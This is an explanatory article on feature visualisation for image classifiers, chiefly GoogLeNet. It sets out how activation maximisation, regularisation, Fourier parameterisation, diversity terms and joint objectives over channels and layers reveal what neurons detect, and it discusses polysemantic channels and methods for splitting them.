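# Joint feature visualisation of neuron groups, channels and whole layers in convolutional networks

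## Neurons, channels, layers and the optimisation of an image

Feature visualisation is a method for studying artificial neural networks that process images. It generates a picture that makes a chosen part of a trained network respond strongly, and a person then inspects the picture for clues to what that part detects. The chosen part can be a single neuron, the smallest unit of the network. Joint feature visualisation targets a channel, a weighted group of channels, or a whole layer, which can contain anywhere from a few dozen neurons to hundreds of thousands. The best-known pictures of this kind come from DeepDream, a 2015 Google program that targets a whole layer.

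### What a convolutional layer computes

A digital image is a block of numbers with a height, a width and three colour values for each pixel. A convolutional layer turns one such block into another using filters. A filter is a small array of weights, for example 7 pixels high, 7 wide and 3 colours deep. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces any negative result with zero. The result is the activation of one neuron, a number that measures how well the patch matches the filter.

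The filter then moves along by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and the calculation repeats with the same weights. In symbols:

a[x, y, z] = max(0, b_z + Σ w_z[i, j, c] · p[s·x + i, s·y + j, c])

Here p is the incoming block, s is the stride, z is the filter's index, and the sum runs over every row i, column j and depth c of the filter. The weights w_z do not depend on x or y, so all neurons with the same z detect the same pattern in different places, and together they form a channel, or feature map. Stacking the channels of all the filters gives a block with a height, a width and a depth, which MathWorks, the maker of Matlab, calls a 3D activation volume.

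Convolutional networks often have pooling layers between the convolutional layers. Pooling layers have no weights. Max pooling slides a small window over each channel and keeps the largest value at each position. With a stride of 2, it halves the height and width. Because each layer takes in patches of the previous one, neurons deeper in the network depend on larger patches of the image. The patch of the image that can affect a neuron is called its receptive field.

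### GoogLeNet

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, the network used in most of the work on joint visualisation. It takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Its first layer applies 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels at a stride of 2, which gives a block of 112 × 112 × 64 neurons. Each filter has 147 weights, which are shared by 12,544 neurons.

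Nine Inception modules follow two further stages of convolution and pooling. Each module runs 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters in parallel, adds a pooling branch, and stacks the outputs along the channel axis. In the first module, the four branches produce 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, 256 in total, on a grid of 28 × 28 positions. Researchers usually treat each module's output as one layer and use the layer names from Lucid, a software library for feature visualisation. The layers mixed3a and mixed3b have 28 × 28 positions, mixed4a to mixed4e have 14 × 14, and mixed5a and mixed5b have 7 × 7. The number of channels grows from 256 in mixed3a to 1,024 in mixed5b as the grid shrinks. The nine layers contain 5,488 channels and about 1.24 million neurons, which is one practical reason to visualise neurons jointly.

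The network learned its weights from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The 2014 competition set contained about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, some of them as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. Seven networks combined, each applied to 144 crops of every image, won the competition with the correct category missing from their top five predictions 6.67% of the time. One network with one crop had an error of 10.07%. The labels cover only the final categories, so nobody specified what the channels in the middle of the network should detect. Feature visualisation is an attempt to find out what they detect after training.

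### Activation maximisation

Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights. Activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and changes the image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed it as a search for

x_max = arg max a(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where θ stands for the trained weights, a is the activation of the chosen unit, and ‖x‖ is the norm of the image, a measure of its overall intensity. The constraint is there because some responses have no upper limit. Before the ReLU, a neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b, and doubling the contrast of x doubles w·x. Once the norm is fixed at ρ, the best image is ρ·w/‖w‖, a scaled copy of the filter. In the first layer, then, the method only returns what a reader of the weights already has.

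Deeper layers have no such closed solution, so one climbs towards it in small steps. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the update as

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε · ∂a/∂x_t

with ε as the step size. The gradient ∂a/∂x lists, for every colour value of every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that value rose a little. Backpropagation, the same chain-rule calculation that serves in training, supplies it.

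Erhan and colleagues optimised input images for networks trained on 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of photographs. They began with random pixels and rescaled the image to the dataset's average norm after every step. Most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them, since nothing guarantees that the function being maximised has a single peak. With 20 × 20 patches, the results no longer agreed. GoogLeNet's input is much larger, at 150,528 numbers, so an image optimised for it is best regarded as one local peak among possibly many.

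### Searching the dataset instead

An easier way to find an image that excites a neuron is to run the whole dataset through the network and keep the images with the highest activations. Erhan and colleagues saw two difficulties with this. One has to decide how many images to keep and what they have in common, and it is hard to tell by eye which part of an image caused the activation. *Learned Features*, a chapter of an online book on interpretable machine learning, gives the example of a channel whose highest-activating photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball. The channel may detect dogs, tennis balls or the pair, and it is impossible to tell which from these photographs. Nguyen and colleagues add that the dataset may not contain an image that would distinguish between such possibilities.

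Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimising an image by following the gradient shows what causes an activation, without the things that merely accompany the cause in photographs. They also value the method's flexibility, which may be the more important advantage for groups of neurons. A dataset may contain no photograph that strongly excites a given combination of channels, but any differentiable function of activations has a gradient that optimisation can follow.

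Dataset examples still have the advantage of showing weak and moderate activations as well as strong ones, and several kinds of image that excite the same unit. Optimisation usually produces one extreme. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) adapted the method to the image generator Stable Diffusion and found that optimisation drove one channel's activation to 14.3, compared with a normal range of 3 to 5. It is sensible to use both methods. When Olah and colleagues optimised an image for one unit in mixed4a, it looked like the tops of dogs' heads. More varied optimised images suggested that the unit responded to fur texture in general, and the dataset examples, which included a spoon of similar colour and texture, supported this.

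### The objectives

The objective is the quantity that optimisation increases by changing the image. Four objectives cover the single neuron and the targets of joint visualisation that build on it. H and W are the height and width of the layer, and v_z is the weight given to channel z.

| Target | Objective | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | a[x, y, z] | Filter z matches at one position |
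| Channel | (1/HW) · Σ over x, y of a[x, y, z] | Filter z matches at many positions |
| Direction | (1/HW) · Σ over x, y, z of v_z · a[x, y, z] | A weighted mixture of filters matches at many positions |
| Layer (DeepDream) | Σ over x, y, z of a[x, y, z]² | Any neurons in the layer have large activations |

The neuron, channel and direction formulas follow *Native Objectives* in the documentation for Lucent, a PyTorch counterpart to Lucid. Lucent uses the neuron at the centre of the grid unless the user picks another, and it also allows a direction at a single position. Lucent averages over the positions of a channel, while some writers sum over them. The sum is HW times the average, so both have the same best image. The choice matters only when a penalty term is added to the objective. A direction with a weight of 1 on one channel and 0 on all the others is the channel objective.

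The Lucid tutorial applies its objectives to the values just before the ReLU, and Erhan and colleagues likewise maximised a unit's total input before its nonlinearity. After a ReLU, a neuron with a negative input outputs zero and has a gradient of zero, so gradient ascent starting from an image of random noise might have no gradient to follow.

### Why plain gradient ascent produces noise

When Olah and colleagues followed the update rule with no further constraint, they obtained images full of noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next. Traces of what the neuron detects in real photographs emerge if the optimisation runs long enough, but the noise dominates.

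Strides are part of the cause. GoogLeNet's first layer has filters 7 pixels wide and a stride of 2, so the pixels along a row alternate between falling under 4 placements of the filter and 3. In two dimensions, each pixel therefore feeds 16, 12 or 9 neurons per channel, depending on its position in a fine grid. The gradient at each pixel is a sum over those neurons, so it shows the same grid pattern. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced the checkerboards in images made by generative networks to similar uneven overlap. Max pooling makes the gradient even more uneven, because it passes a signal back only to the input that had the largest value.

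The other part is the networks' own sensitivity to high frequencies. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point out that natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, while networks react strongly to small high-frequency changes that people barely notice. Adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, exploit the same sensitivity. Training on photographs plausibly did little to suppress responses to patterns that photographs hardly contain. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the noise forms.

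### Regularisation and parameterisation

Researchers can steer the search back towards readable images in two ways, each of which affects the result differently. Regularisation adds a constraint or a penalty. Parameterisation describes the image using variables other than its pixels and optimises those variables instead.

Random transformations are the form of regularisation that takes the least computation. Before each step the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount, so that the search maximises the average objective over many slightly different versions. A noise pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid loses its effect after a shift of one pixel. In the Lucid tutorial, the objective for channel 476 of mixed4a after 512 steps was 2,420 with no transformations, 1,853 with shifts of up to 2 pixels, and 1,196, about half the original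 score, with shifts, scaling and rotation together. Transformations probably also bias the search towards coarse, sturdy patterns, so a channel that depends on exact spacing or orientation may look less selective than it is.

Frequency penalties reduce the noise directly. The search maximises a(x) − λR(x), where R measures roughness and λ sets how much it counts. A common R is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. But edges are high-frequency patterns too, and many neurons detect them. A penalty strong enough to remove the noise also softens real contours, so smooth blobs in the picture may come from the penalty rather than the neuron. A bilateral filter, which smooths within regions but preserves the boundaries between them, reduces this damage somewhat.

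The Fourier parameterisation is subtler. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, and the program can store the strength and position of each wave in place of the pixels. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write it as

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

where z holds the variables to optimise, w is a fixed factor that favours low frequencies, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns waves back into pixels. The factor w enters twice in a step of plain gradient ascent: once when the gradient passes back from the image to z, and again when the change in z passes forward to the image. Each frequency therefore moves at a speed proportional to w². If w falls as 1/f, the default in Lucent, stripes that repeat every 2 pixels grow 1,024 times more slowly than stripes that repeat every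 64, for the same gradient in the image. With an optimiser that evens out the step sizes across the variables, the ratio is nearer to 32. Broad shapes settle first in either case.

Colours need separate treatment because the red, green and blue values of a pixel in a photograph tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and used a matrix factorisation, the Cholesky decomposition, to replace the three colours with uncorrelated variables. In Lucent, a sigmoid function then maps each colour value to the range from 0 to 1.

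This change of variables does not exclude any image. High frequencies can still build up if the gradient keeps pushing for them, and the objective has the same peaks, but the change affects which peak the optimisation reaches and how quickly. In the Lucid tutorial, another channel of mixed4a reached a score of 809 after 512 steps with ordinary pixels and 1,191 with decorrelated Fourier variables. Transformations improved the picture but lowered the score, whereas this method improves both. Olah and colleagues could not decide whether it merely speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. The difference hardly matters for interpreting the images, since every run stops after a finite number of steps. Some of the smooth structure and palette will reflect w and the colour statistics of ImageNet.

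A related technique is to start with a small image and enlarge it during optimisation. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies feature visualisation to a model of responses in the human brain, with a face-selective region as the target. Compared with a baseline that started at full size, growing the image from 64 to 128 to 256 pixels raised the ratio of the target's activation to the average of the other regions from 3.59 to 13.33. A 64-pixel image has little room for fine noise, and the overall layout forms before the image is large enough to hold it.

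Nguyen and colleagues observe that hand-made constraints of these kinds mostly correct local statistics. An image optimised for the category "bell pepper" may still show scattered shiny green fragments instead of a whole pepper. Learned priors constrain the image further by using a second network G, trained on photographs, to convert a short code h into a realistic image. The search then maximises a(G(h)) − R(h) over codes, which contain 4,096 numbers in one version. The resulting pictures look much more like photographs, but their realism comes partly from G. If G can draw wheels only on cars, a wheel detector will appear to detect cars, the same problem as in the example of the dog and the tennis ball. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the two networks' contributions. Simpler constraints give uglier images that depend more directly on the network under study.

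### The recipe of 2017

Olah and colleagues combined the Fourier parameterisation, decorrelated colours and random transformations into a procedure that later work has often copied or adapted. It starts from random values of z and repeats the following for 2,560 steps:

1. Convert z into an image and pad it by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor drawn at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
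4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding and run the result through the network as far as the target layer.
7. Compute the objective, trace its gradient back through the transformations to z, and update z with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05.

Adam is a standard optimiser that adjusts the step for each variable according to its recent gradients. The final image is the one z encodes after the last step, without any transformation.

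Researchers still use the same techniques. Zhu and Cangelosi run 1,000 steps in Fourier space with random shifts, scaling and rotation, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski combine similar transformations with damping of high frequencies in the gradient. However, Fel and colleagues found that deeper networks need more and larger transformations, and that in some recent architectures the high frequencies return whatever one does, which led them to develop their own method, MACO. The combination of techniques works well on GoogLeNet, and Olah and colleagues used it mostly with the channel objective.

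## A channel: many neurons sharing one filter

A channel in GoogLeNet's Inception modules contains between 49 and 784 neurons. The channel objective, J_z, is their average activation and is the default objective in Lucent. Images optimised for it often repeat the same curve, eye or tuft of fur. The repetition comes partly from what the channel detects and partly from the averaging.

### The gradient of an average

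The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∂J_z/∂p = (1/HW) · Σ over x, y of ∂a[x, y, z]/∂p

Here p stands for the image. Each term on the right is the gradient for optimising one neuron alone. It is zero outside the neuron's receptive field. Inside, it depends only on the patch of image there, because every neuron in the channel applies the same weights. If the image shifts by a whole number of grid steps, the activations shift with it, apart from effects at the edges, a property called translation equivariance. A pattern that excites one neuron therefore excites any other neuron whose receptive field contains it, and following the averaged gradient produces the pattern in all of these receptive fields. The neuron objective keeps only one term of the sum, so optimising it produces the pattern once and leaves the rest of the image close to its starting noise.

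Neurons in the same channel have overlapping receptive fields. GoogLeNet's filter sizes and strides give a neuron in mixed3a a receptive field up to 59 pixels wide, but neighbouring neurons are only 8 pixels apart. Two neighbours can therefore share 51 of their 59 columns, and a pixel in the middle of the image can feed about 54 neurons of the same channel. Their gradients often have opposite signs at that pixel, so the optimised image is a compromise between them and may not look like the pattern that most strongly activates any one neuron.

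Averaging over positions does not remove the noise that strides produce. The 8-pixel spacing is the product of three strides of 2, so every neuron in the channel lines up with the grid in the same way, and a noise pattern that activates one neuron can activate them all. The random single-pixel shifts are therefore still necessary.

### Eight pixels in a ring

A one-dimensional example is small enough to solve by hand. Take eight pixels joined in a ring, so that pixel 8 is next to pixel 1, with values between −1 (black) and 1 (white). The filter has weights (−1, 2, −1) and no bias, and there is one neuron per pixel:

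a_i = max(0, 2p_i − p_(i−1) − p_(i+1))

This filter detects a bright spot, a pixel lighter than its two neighbours. The neuron at pixel 2 reaches its highest possible activation, 4, when pixel 2 is white and pixels 1 and 3 are black. The other five pixels don't affect this neuron.

The channel objective is the mean of all eight activations. Each activation is the larger of zero and a linear function of the pixels, so the mean is convex. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so there is a best image in which every pixel is either black or white. In such an image, a black pixel has an activation of 0, and a white pixel has an activation of 2 for each black neighbour. The activations therefore sum to twice the number of places around the ring where black meets white. There are at most eight such places, and only alternating stripes have all eight, which gives a total of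 16 and a mean of 2.

| Pixels 1 to 8 | Activation at pixel 2 | Channel mean |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.75 |
| −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 | 4 | 2 |

All three images activate the neuron equally, but their means differ. No small change to any pixel raises the mean of the middle row, so gradient ascent stops if it gets there, leaving the bright spots unevenly spaced. Something similar probably causes some of the irregular spacing in real channel images.

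The stripes depend on the ReLU. Without it, the black pixels would have activations of −4 and would cancel the white ones exactly. The mean activation would be zero for every image, because each pixel enters three neurons with weights −1, 2 and −1, which sum to zero. The gradient would then be zero everywhere, so the search could not change the starting image.

This matters in practice, because the Lucid tutorial takes its objectives just before the ReLU. In a deeper layer with a stride of 1, and ignoring the edges, the mean before the ReLU is

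b_z + Σ over c of W_zc · m_c

where m_c is the mean activation of incoming channel c and W_zc is the sum of all the filter's weights on that channel. The gradient does not generally vanish, since earlier ReLUs allow the means m_c to change. But the arrangement of the weights within the filter has dropped out, and only their sums remain. A filter that compares one side of its patch with the other could lose most of its pattern this way. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen channels of mixed3a of this kind. They respond to fine texture on one side and smooth or coarse texture on the other, and their weights on fine-texture channels are positive on one side and negative on the other. In a mean taken before the ReLU, those weights should largely cancel. The neuron objective keeps the contrast.

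### Repetition and texture

The filter in the ring detects a single bright spot, but someone who saw only the channel's best image would think it detects stripes. Repetition in a channel image is therefore poor evidence that the channel detects a texture. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* likewise describes the mixed3a pictures as a tiling of small receptive fields. A better test is to optimise for one neuron and see whether the pattern still repeats inside its receptive field. If it does, the repetition cannot come from averaging over the channel's positions.

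Some researchers treat repetition as a fault to remove. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) shows it in images optimised for output classes as well as in those for channels. ResNet-50, one of the networks used in the paper, computes its class scores from the averages of its last channels, so the same arithmetic applies to its class images. That arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, because the paper also shows repetitive class images from vision transformers.

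Görgün and colleagues match activations to those of real images rather than maximising them. They record how each channel's activations are distributed over a set of reference images, then change the generated image until its sorted activations match. A channel that is strongly active at 5% of positions in the reference images should end up strongly active at about 5% of positions in the generated image, so a pattern repeats only as much as it does in the references. The drawback is that the generated image can also pick up incidental features of the references. For a channel in the middle of the network, the references are the patches that activate it most, and these may all contain grass as well as a beak. The method reduces this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target, so the result depends on the quality of that estimate.

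*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes an older and simpler remedy, which is to bias the optimisation towards the centre of the image. The results contain far fewer duplicated fragments, though they sometimes still show more than one object.

### When a single neuron is more informative

By mixed4c, the patterns are complex enough that the neuron objective is often more helpful than the channel objective, according to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. The layer contains many wheel detectors, as well as channels that respond only to dogs on leads.

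The likely reason is that the channel's 196 neurons depend on nearly the same picture at slightly different offsets. The receptive field of a neuron in mixed4c can be 299 pixels wide, more than the whole 224-pixel input, and neighbouring neurons are only 16 pixels apart. A dog on a lead needs an animal at one end of a strap, and the image has no room for 196 of these arrangements, so averaging favours pieces that can recur at short intervals, such as patches of fur and lengths of strap. The neuron objective can devote the whole image to one arrangement. The choice of objective matters much less for fur or brickwork, because a texture looks the same either way.

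The neuron objective requires a choice of position. A 14 × 14 grid has no exact centre, so Lucent defaults to the lower right of the four central neurons. A neuron near the edge would be a worse choice because part of its receptive field falls outside the image, where the network receives only padding.

### The diversity term

Either objective normally yields one picture, but a channel may respond strongly to several different things. One way to find them is to start the optimisation from different photographs, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune did in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. *Feature Visualization* introduced a simpler method, optimising several images at once and adding a term to the objective that increases as the images become less alike.

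The measure of likeness comes from style transfer, a technique that repaints a photograph in the style of another picture. It uses the Gram matrix of a layer, which has one entry for every pair of channels i and j:

G_ij = Σ over x, y of a[x, y, i] · a[x, y, j]

An entry is large when both channels are strongly active at the same positions. The sum discards the positions themselves, so moving an object across the image leaves the matrix almost unchanged. This is useful here, since the images cannot become "different" merely by showing the same ball in different corners. For a batch of images numbered m and n, the diversity term is

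C = −Σ over m, n ≠ m of (vec(G_m) · vec(G_n)) / (‖vec(G_m)‖ ‖vec(G_n)‖)

where vec writes the entries of a matrix as one long list. Each fraction is a cosine similarity. With activations taken after the ReLU it lies between 0, for images whose Gram matrices have nothing in common, and 1, for images with the same mix of channels. Four images make twelve ordered pairs, so C ranges from −12 to 0. The search maximises the channel objective plus λC, with λ setting the strength of the pressure. Style transfer makes Gram matrices more alike, and this term does the reverse.

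For channel 143 of mixed4a, the unit mentioned earlier, this term produced the varied images that suggested it responds to fur instead of dogs' heads. Some lacked the eyes of the first image, and one had edges that curved upwards instead of downwards, so neither detail was essential. The images for channel 97 in the same layer showed four different curved patterns. Those for channel 9 of mixed5a showed several kinds of ball, with quite different colours and surfaces.

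*Feature Visualization* also lists the faults of the method. The diversity term can add unrelated artefacts, such as stray eyes, and make images differ in unnatural ways. Ideally, one picture would show footballs and another golf or tennis balls, but the term does not specifically favour that kind of division. It rewards any change in the mix of active channels, whether or not the channel under study responds to it. It is therefore sensible to measure the channel's activation on each finished image separately.

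The diversity term is more convincing when it fails to produce variety, because a feature that persists despite pressure to remove it cannot be explained as an artefact. For channel 136 of mixed3a, one of the channels that compare two textures, every image in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* kept the contrast between the two sides. Other patterns formed along the boundary, but they probably lay outside the part of the image that strongly affects the neuron. In *Curve Detectors*, a study of a group of channels in mixed3b, the diversity term also produced only curves.

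Even so, optimisation finds only the strongest responses, so it could miss a second, weaker one. *Curve Detectors* tested this on channel 379 of mixed3b. Nick Cammarata, one of its authors, sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing their activations. The patches that activated the channel most strongly were reliably curves, but across the whole dataset, curves and imperfect curves accounted for about 55% of its total activation. The true share is probably higher, because many of the remaining patches contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The optimised images alone would still have suggested a share close to 100%.

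### Channels that respond to unrelated things

The images for channel 55 of mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars. Unlike the balls, these have no obvious common description. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the same channel and listed cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that some subtle shared property might explain all three, because the images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, each with its own details.

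They call such a channel, which responds strongly to several unrelated things, a polysemantic neuron, using "neuron" for the whole filter rather than for one of its positions. They distinguish it from a feature that responds to several versions of one thing, such as a GoogLeNet channel that detects dog heads facing either way by combining separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads from earlier layers. By this definition, the cat and car channel is polysemantic and the ball channel is not.

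It is not always clear whether a channel detects one concept or several. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* reports that some channels from mixed4d onwards react to multiple unrelated concepts, though in mixed4e the concepts usually still look alike. One channel responds to both sombreros and satellite dishes, and another to turtle shells and fretted instruments. The first channel is polysemantic if we count objects, but if we count shapes, it may detect only a shallow dish, of which both objects are examples.

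*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, gives a more recent and stricter definition. The activations must be large for two distinct concepts, and changing them must affect the model's behaviour for both. Diverse images can show only that the first condition is met. Testing the second for channel 55 would mean altering the channel's activations and checking whether the network's handling of both cats and cars changes.

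Minimising a channel's average activation before the ReLU produces an image of what suppresses the channel. *Learned Features* shows wheels in the positive image for channel 484 of mixed4d and something like eyes in the negative image. This does not make the channel polysemantic, because after the ReLU the next layer receives zero whether a neuron is mildly or strongly suppressed.

Olah and colleagues traced the weights of a circuit that may explain why training would produce a channel for both cats and cars. They found a channel in mixed4c that detects cars and little else, responding to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such channel and instead spreads the car signal over several channels that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. They call this superposition, and suggest that it lets the network represent more features than it has channels.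 As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can distinguish them by the overall pattern of activity. This one circuit is good evidence that the mixture does not come from an inability to distinguish cars from dogs, because the network had already separated them before mixing them. Saving channels is a plausible explanation, but the weights do not establish it.

Polysemantic channels make a network much harder to analyse. If a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections that can't be interpreted separately.

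### Splitting a channel in two

A channel image may show only one of a polysemantic channel's concepts, or blend several into something hard to recognise. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, which responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. An image optimised for it contains parts of both.

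Their solution is to split the channel and visualise the parts separately. They first measured how much each channel in the preceding layer contributed to channel 1660, once for photographs of clocks and once for photographs of cauliflowers. The two lists of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47. This was below their threshold of 0.5, so they counted the channel as polysemantic. They then built a new layer with three altered copies of the channel:

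- One copy lacks the incoming connections that matter mainly for cauliflowers.
- One copy lacks those that matter mainly for clocks.
- A residual copy keeps only the connections that belong to neither. It has a weight of −1, because the other two copies both include these connections and would otherwise count them twice.

Together the three copies restore the original channel, so the network's output does not change. The new images mostly separate clocks from cauliflowers, although a faint cauliflower pattern remains in the clock image. Hesse and colleagues also measured all the channels in the layer that met their criterion. The first copy's activation averaged 114% of the original channel's on photographs of the first concept and −9% on photographs of the second. The second copy averaged 125% on its own concept and −21% on the other. This is stronger evidence of two features than a pair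 of diverse images, because the two responses depend on different inputs and can be separated by removing connections.

The method relies on class labels to determine where to cut, which limits it to concepts that follow the categories. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels. It groups the positions or patches that activate a unit most strongly by which units in the previous layer contributed, then divides the incoming weights among new units, one per group. The new units' values add up exactly to the original unit's value before its activation function. In tests on the vision transformer DINOv2, accuracy stayed at 84.3%, while a score for how alike each unit's top examples are rose from 36.2 to about 65. So far DUNE covers only fully connected layers and 1 × 1 convolutions, so it would not apply to GoogLeNet's larger filters.

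Bağcı and colleagues split each unit independently, so the same concept can turn up among the parts of many units. GoogLeNet's car feature would be an example. Splitting the dog channels could give a small car detector from each, but making an image of the whole car feature would require a combination of channels as the target.

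## Several channels at once: sums, interpolations and directions

When a network spreads a feature over several channels, as GoogLeNet does with cars in mixed4d, visualising the whole feature requires an objective that combines those channels. The combination can be a plain sum, a gradual blend of two channels, or a set of weights for the whole layer. All of these are easiest to describe as vectors.

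### Activation space

The activations of all the channels at one position of a layer can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per channel, which is 528 dimensions for mixed4d. *Feature Visualization* uses the term "activation space" for the space of all possible combinations of activations. One photograph gives 196 points in the space of mixed4d, one for each position.

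A target for visualisation is a vector v in the same space, with one weight per channel. In a layer with only three channels, (0, 1, 0) stands for the second channel alone, (1, 1, 0) for the first two together, and (0.5, 2, −1) for a weighted combination that subtracts the third channel. A single channel is therefore a vector along one axis. The dot product v·a = Σ v_z · a_z turns the activations a at one position into a single number, and the direction objective is the average of that number over all positions.

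A larger space has one coordinate for every neuron in the layer (103,488 in mixed4d), so a channel can have different weights at different positions. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) use such a space for ResNet-50 in *Probing the Probes*. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept from the layer's activations, and use its weights as the concept's direction. The direction for "building" often gave weight to the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Probes with only one weight per channel, which cannot single out the corners, showed this effect much less.

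### Sums and dot products

The simplest joint objective adds two channel objectives. A weighted sum multiplies each objective by a number first. A dot product is a weighted sum over all the channels in a layer, though many of the weights may be zero. Doubling every weight doubles the score but leaves the best image the same. A negative weight makes the search suppress that channel. The *Feature Visualization* page of the Xplique library's documentation gives an example that combines an output class, a whole layer and a channel, with weights of 1, 3 and −5. A sum across layers like this one is a valid objective, but it doesn't correspond to a vector in one activation space.

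The sum of two channels' activations can be high even if only one channel is active. Activations of (10, 0) and (5, 5) both add up to 10. Increasing either activation by one unit raises the sum by one, so gradient ascent mostly increases the one that responds more strongly to changes in the image.

The ring of eight pixels gives an extreme case. Its filter (−1, 2, −1) detects bright spots, and alternating black and white pixels give that channel its highest mean, 2. A second channel, with weights (1, 1, 1), detects general brightness. The two channels' means are 2 and 0.5 for the alternating ring, and 0 and 3 for an entirely white ring. The white ring maximises the sum of the two means, even though it leaves the bright-spot channel completely inactive.

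A notebook for Lucid contains a milder example from GoogLeNet. After 512 steps, the objective for channel 111 of mixed4b, nicknamed "large fluffy", reached 791. Channel 476 of mixed4a, nicknamed "art", reached 1,147, and the sum of the two reached 1,273. That is 11% above the art channel's score alone and well below 1,938, the total of the separate scores. Because 1,273 could be 1,147 plus 126 or 637 plus 636, anyone who interprets a joint image should record the two activations separately.

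### The cosine objective

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues maximise the cosine similarity between the activations and the direction:

x* = arg max (f(x) · v) / ‖f(x)‖

Here f(x) is the layer's block of activations for image x, and v has length 1. Dividing by ‖f(x)‖ removes the effect of the activations' overall size, so the objective depends only on their proportions. The table compares this objective with several others for two channels with equal weights.

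| Activations | Sum | Cosine | Sum × cosine² | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0.71 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (8, 2) | 10 | 0.86 | 7.4 | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The cosine distinguishes balanced activations from unbalanced ones, but it gives (0.1, 0.1) the same perfect score as (5, 5), so an image that barely activates either channel can get the maximum score. The cosine also falls when any channel outside the target becomes active. If a third channel with a weight of zero has an activation of 10, the score of (5, 5) drops from 1 to 0.58, while the sum stays at 10. A cosine image may therefore lack things that normally accompany the feature in photographs, which makes it a cleaner picture of the direction but perhaps a less typical example of what activates it.

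Ignoring size also assumes that a direction means the same thing at every strength. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling a layer's activations can switch neurons in later layers on or off, so weak and strong activity along one direction may affect the rest of the network differently.

A common compromise is to multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine, as in the fourth column of the table. A higher power makes the angle matter more, and Xplique uses a power of 2 by default. With that power, (5, 5) scores higher than both (10, 0) and (0.1, 0.1).

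### Minimum and product

The minimum and the product of two activations test joint activity more strictly than their sum does. This comparison is based on the formulas, not on experiments.

The minimum rises only when the weaker activation rises, so the search increases that activation until it catches up with the other. The gradient then switches to the other channel, and the image may alternate between the two instead of settling. If one channel typically reaches 800 and the other 1,600, equal activations are a larger fraction of the first channel's usual peak, so it would be sensible to divide each activation by its channel's best score first.

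The product has a smoother gradient, but its derivative with respect to one activation is the other activation, so the search hardly moves if both start near zero. If the activations are taken before the ReLU, the search could also raise the score by suppressing both channels, because −5 times −5 is 25, the same as 5 times 5. The sum of the logarithms of the two activations has the same best image as the product, as long as both activations are positive, and its gradient is largest with respect to the weaker one.

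With either formula, averaging over positions before combining the channels gives a different target from averaging afterwards. Suppose one channel is active only in the left half of the picture and the other only in the right half. The minimum of their averages is high, but the average of the minima at each position is zero. Taking the minimum of the averages therefore suits features that belong in different places, such as a car's windows and wheels, while averaging the minima suits features that should coincide, such as a colour and a texture.

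### Adding channels together

The best-known pairing in *Feature Visualization* is the sum of a channel for black-and-white images and a channel for mosaics, which produces a black-and-white mosaic. The article compares this to arithmetic on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words and can be added and subtracted to express analogies.

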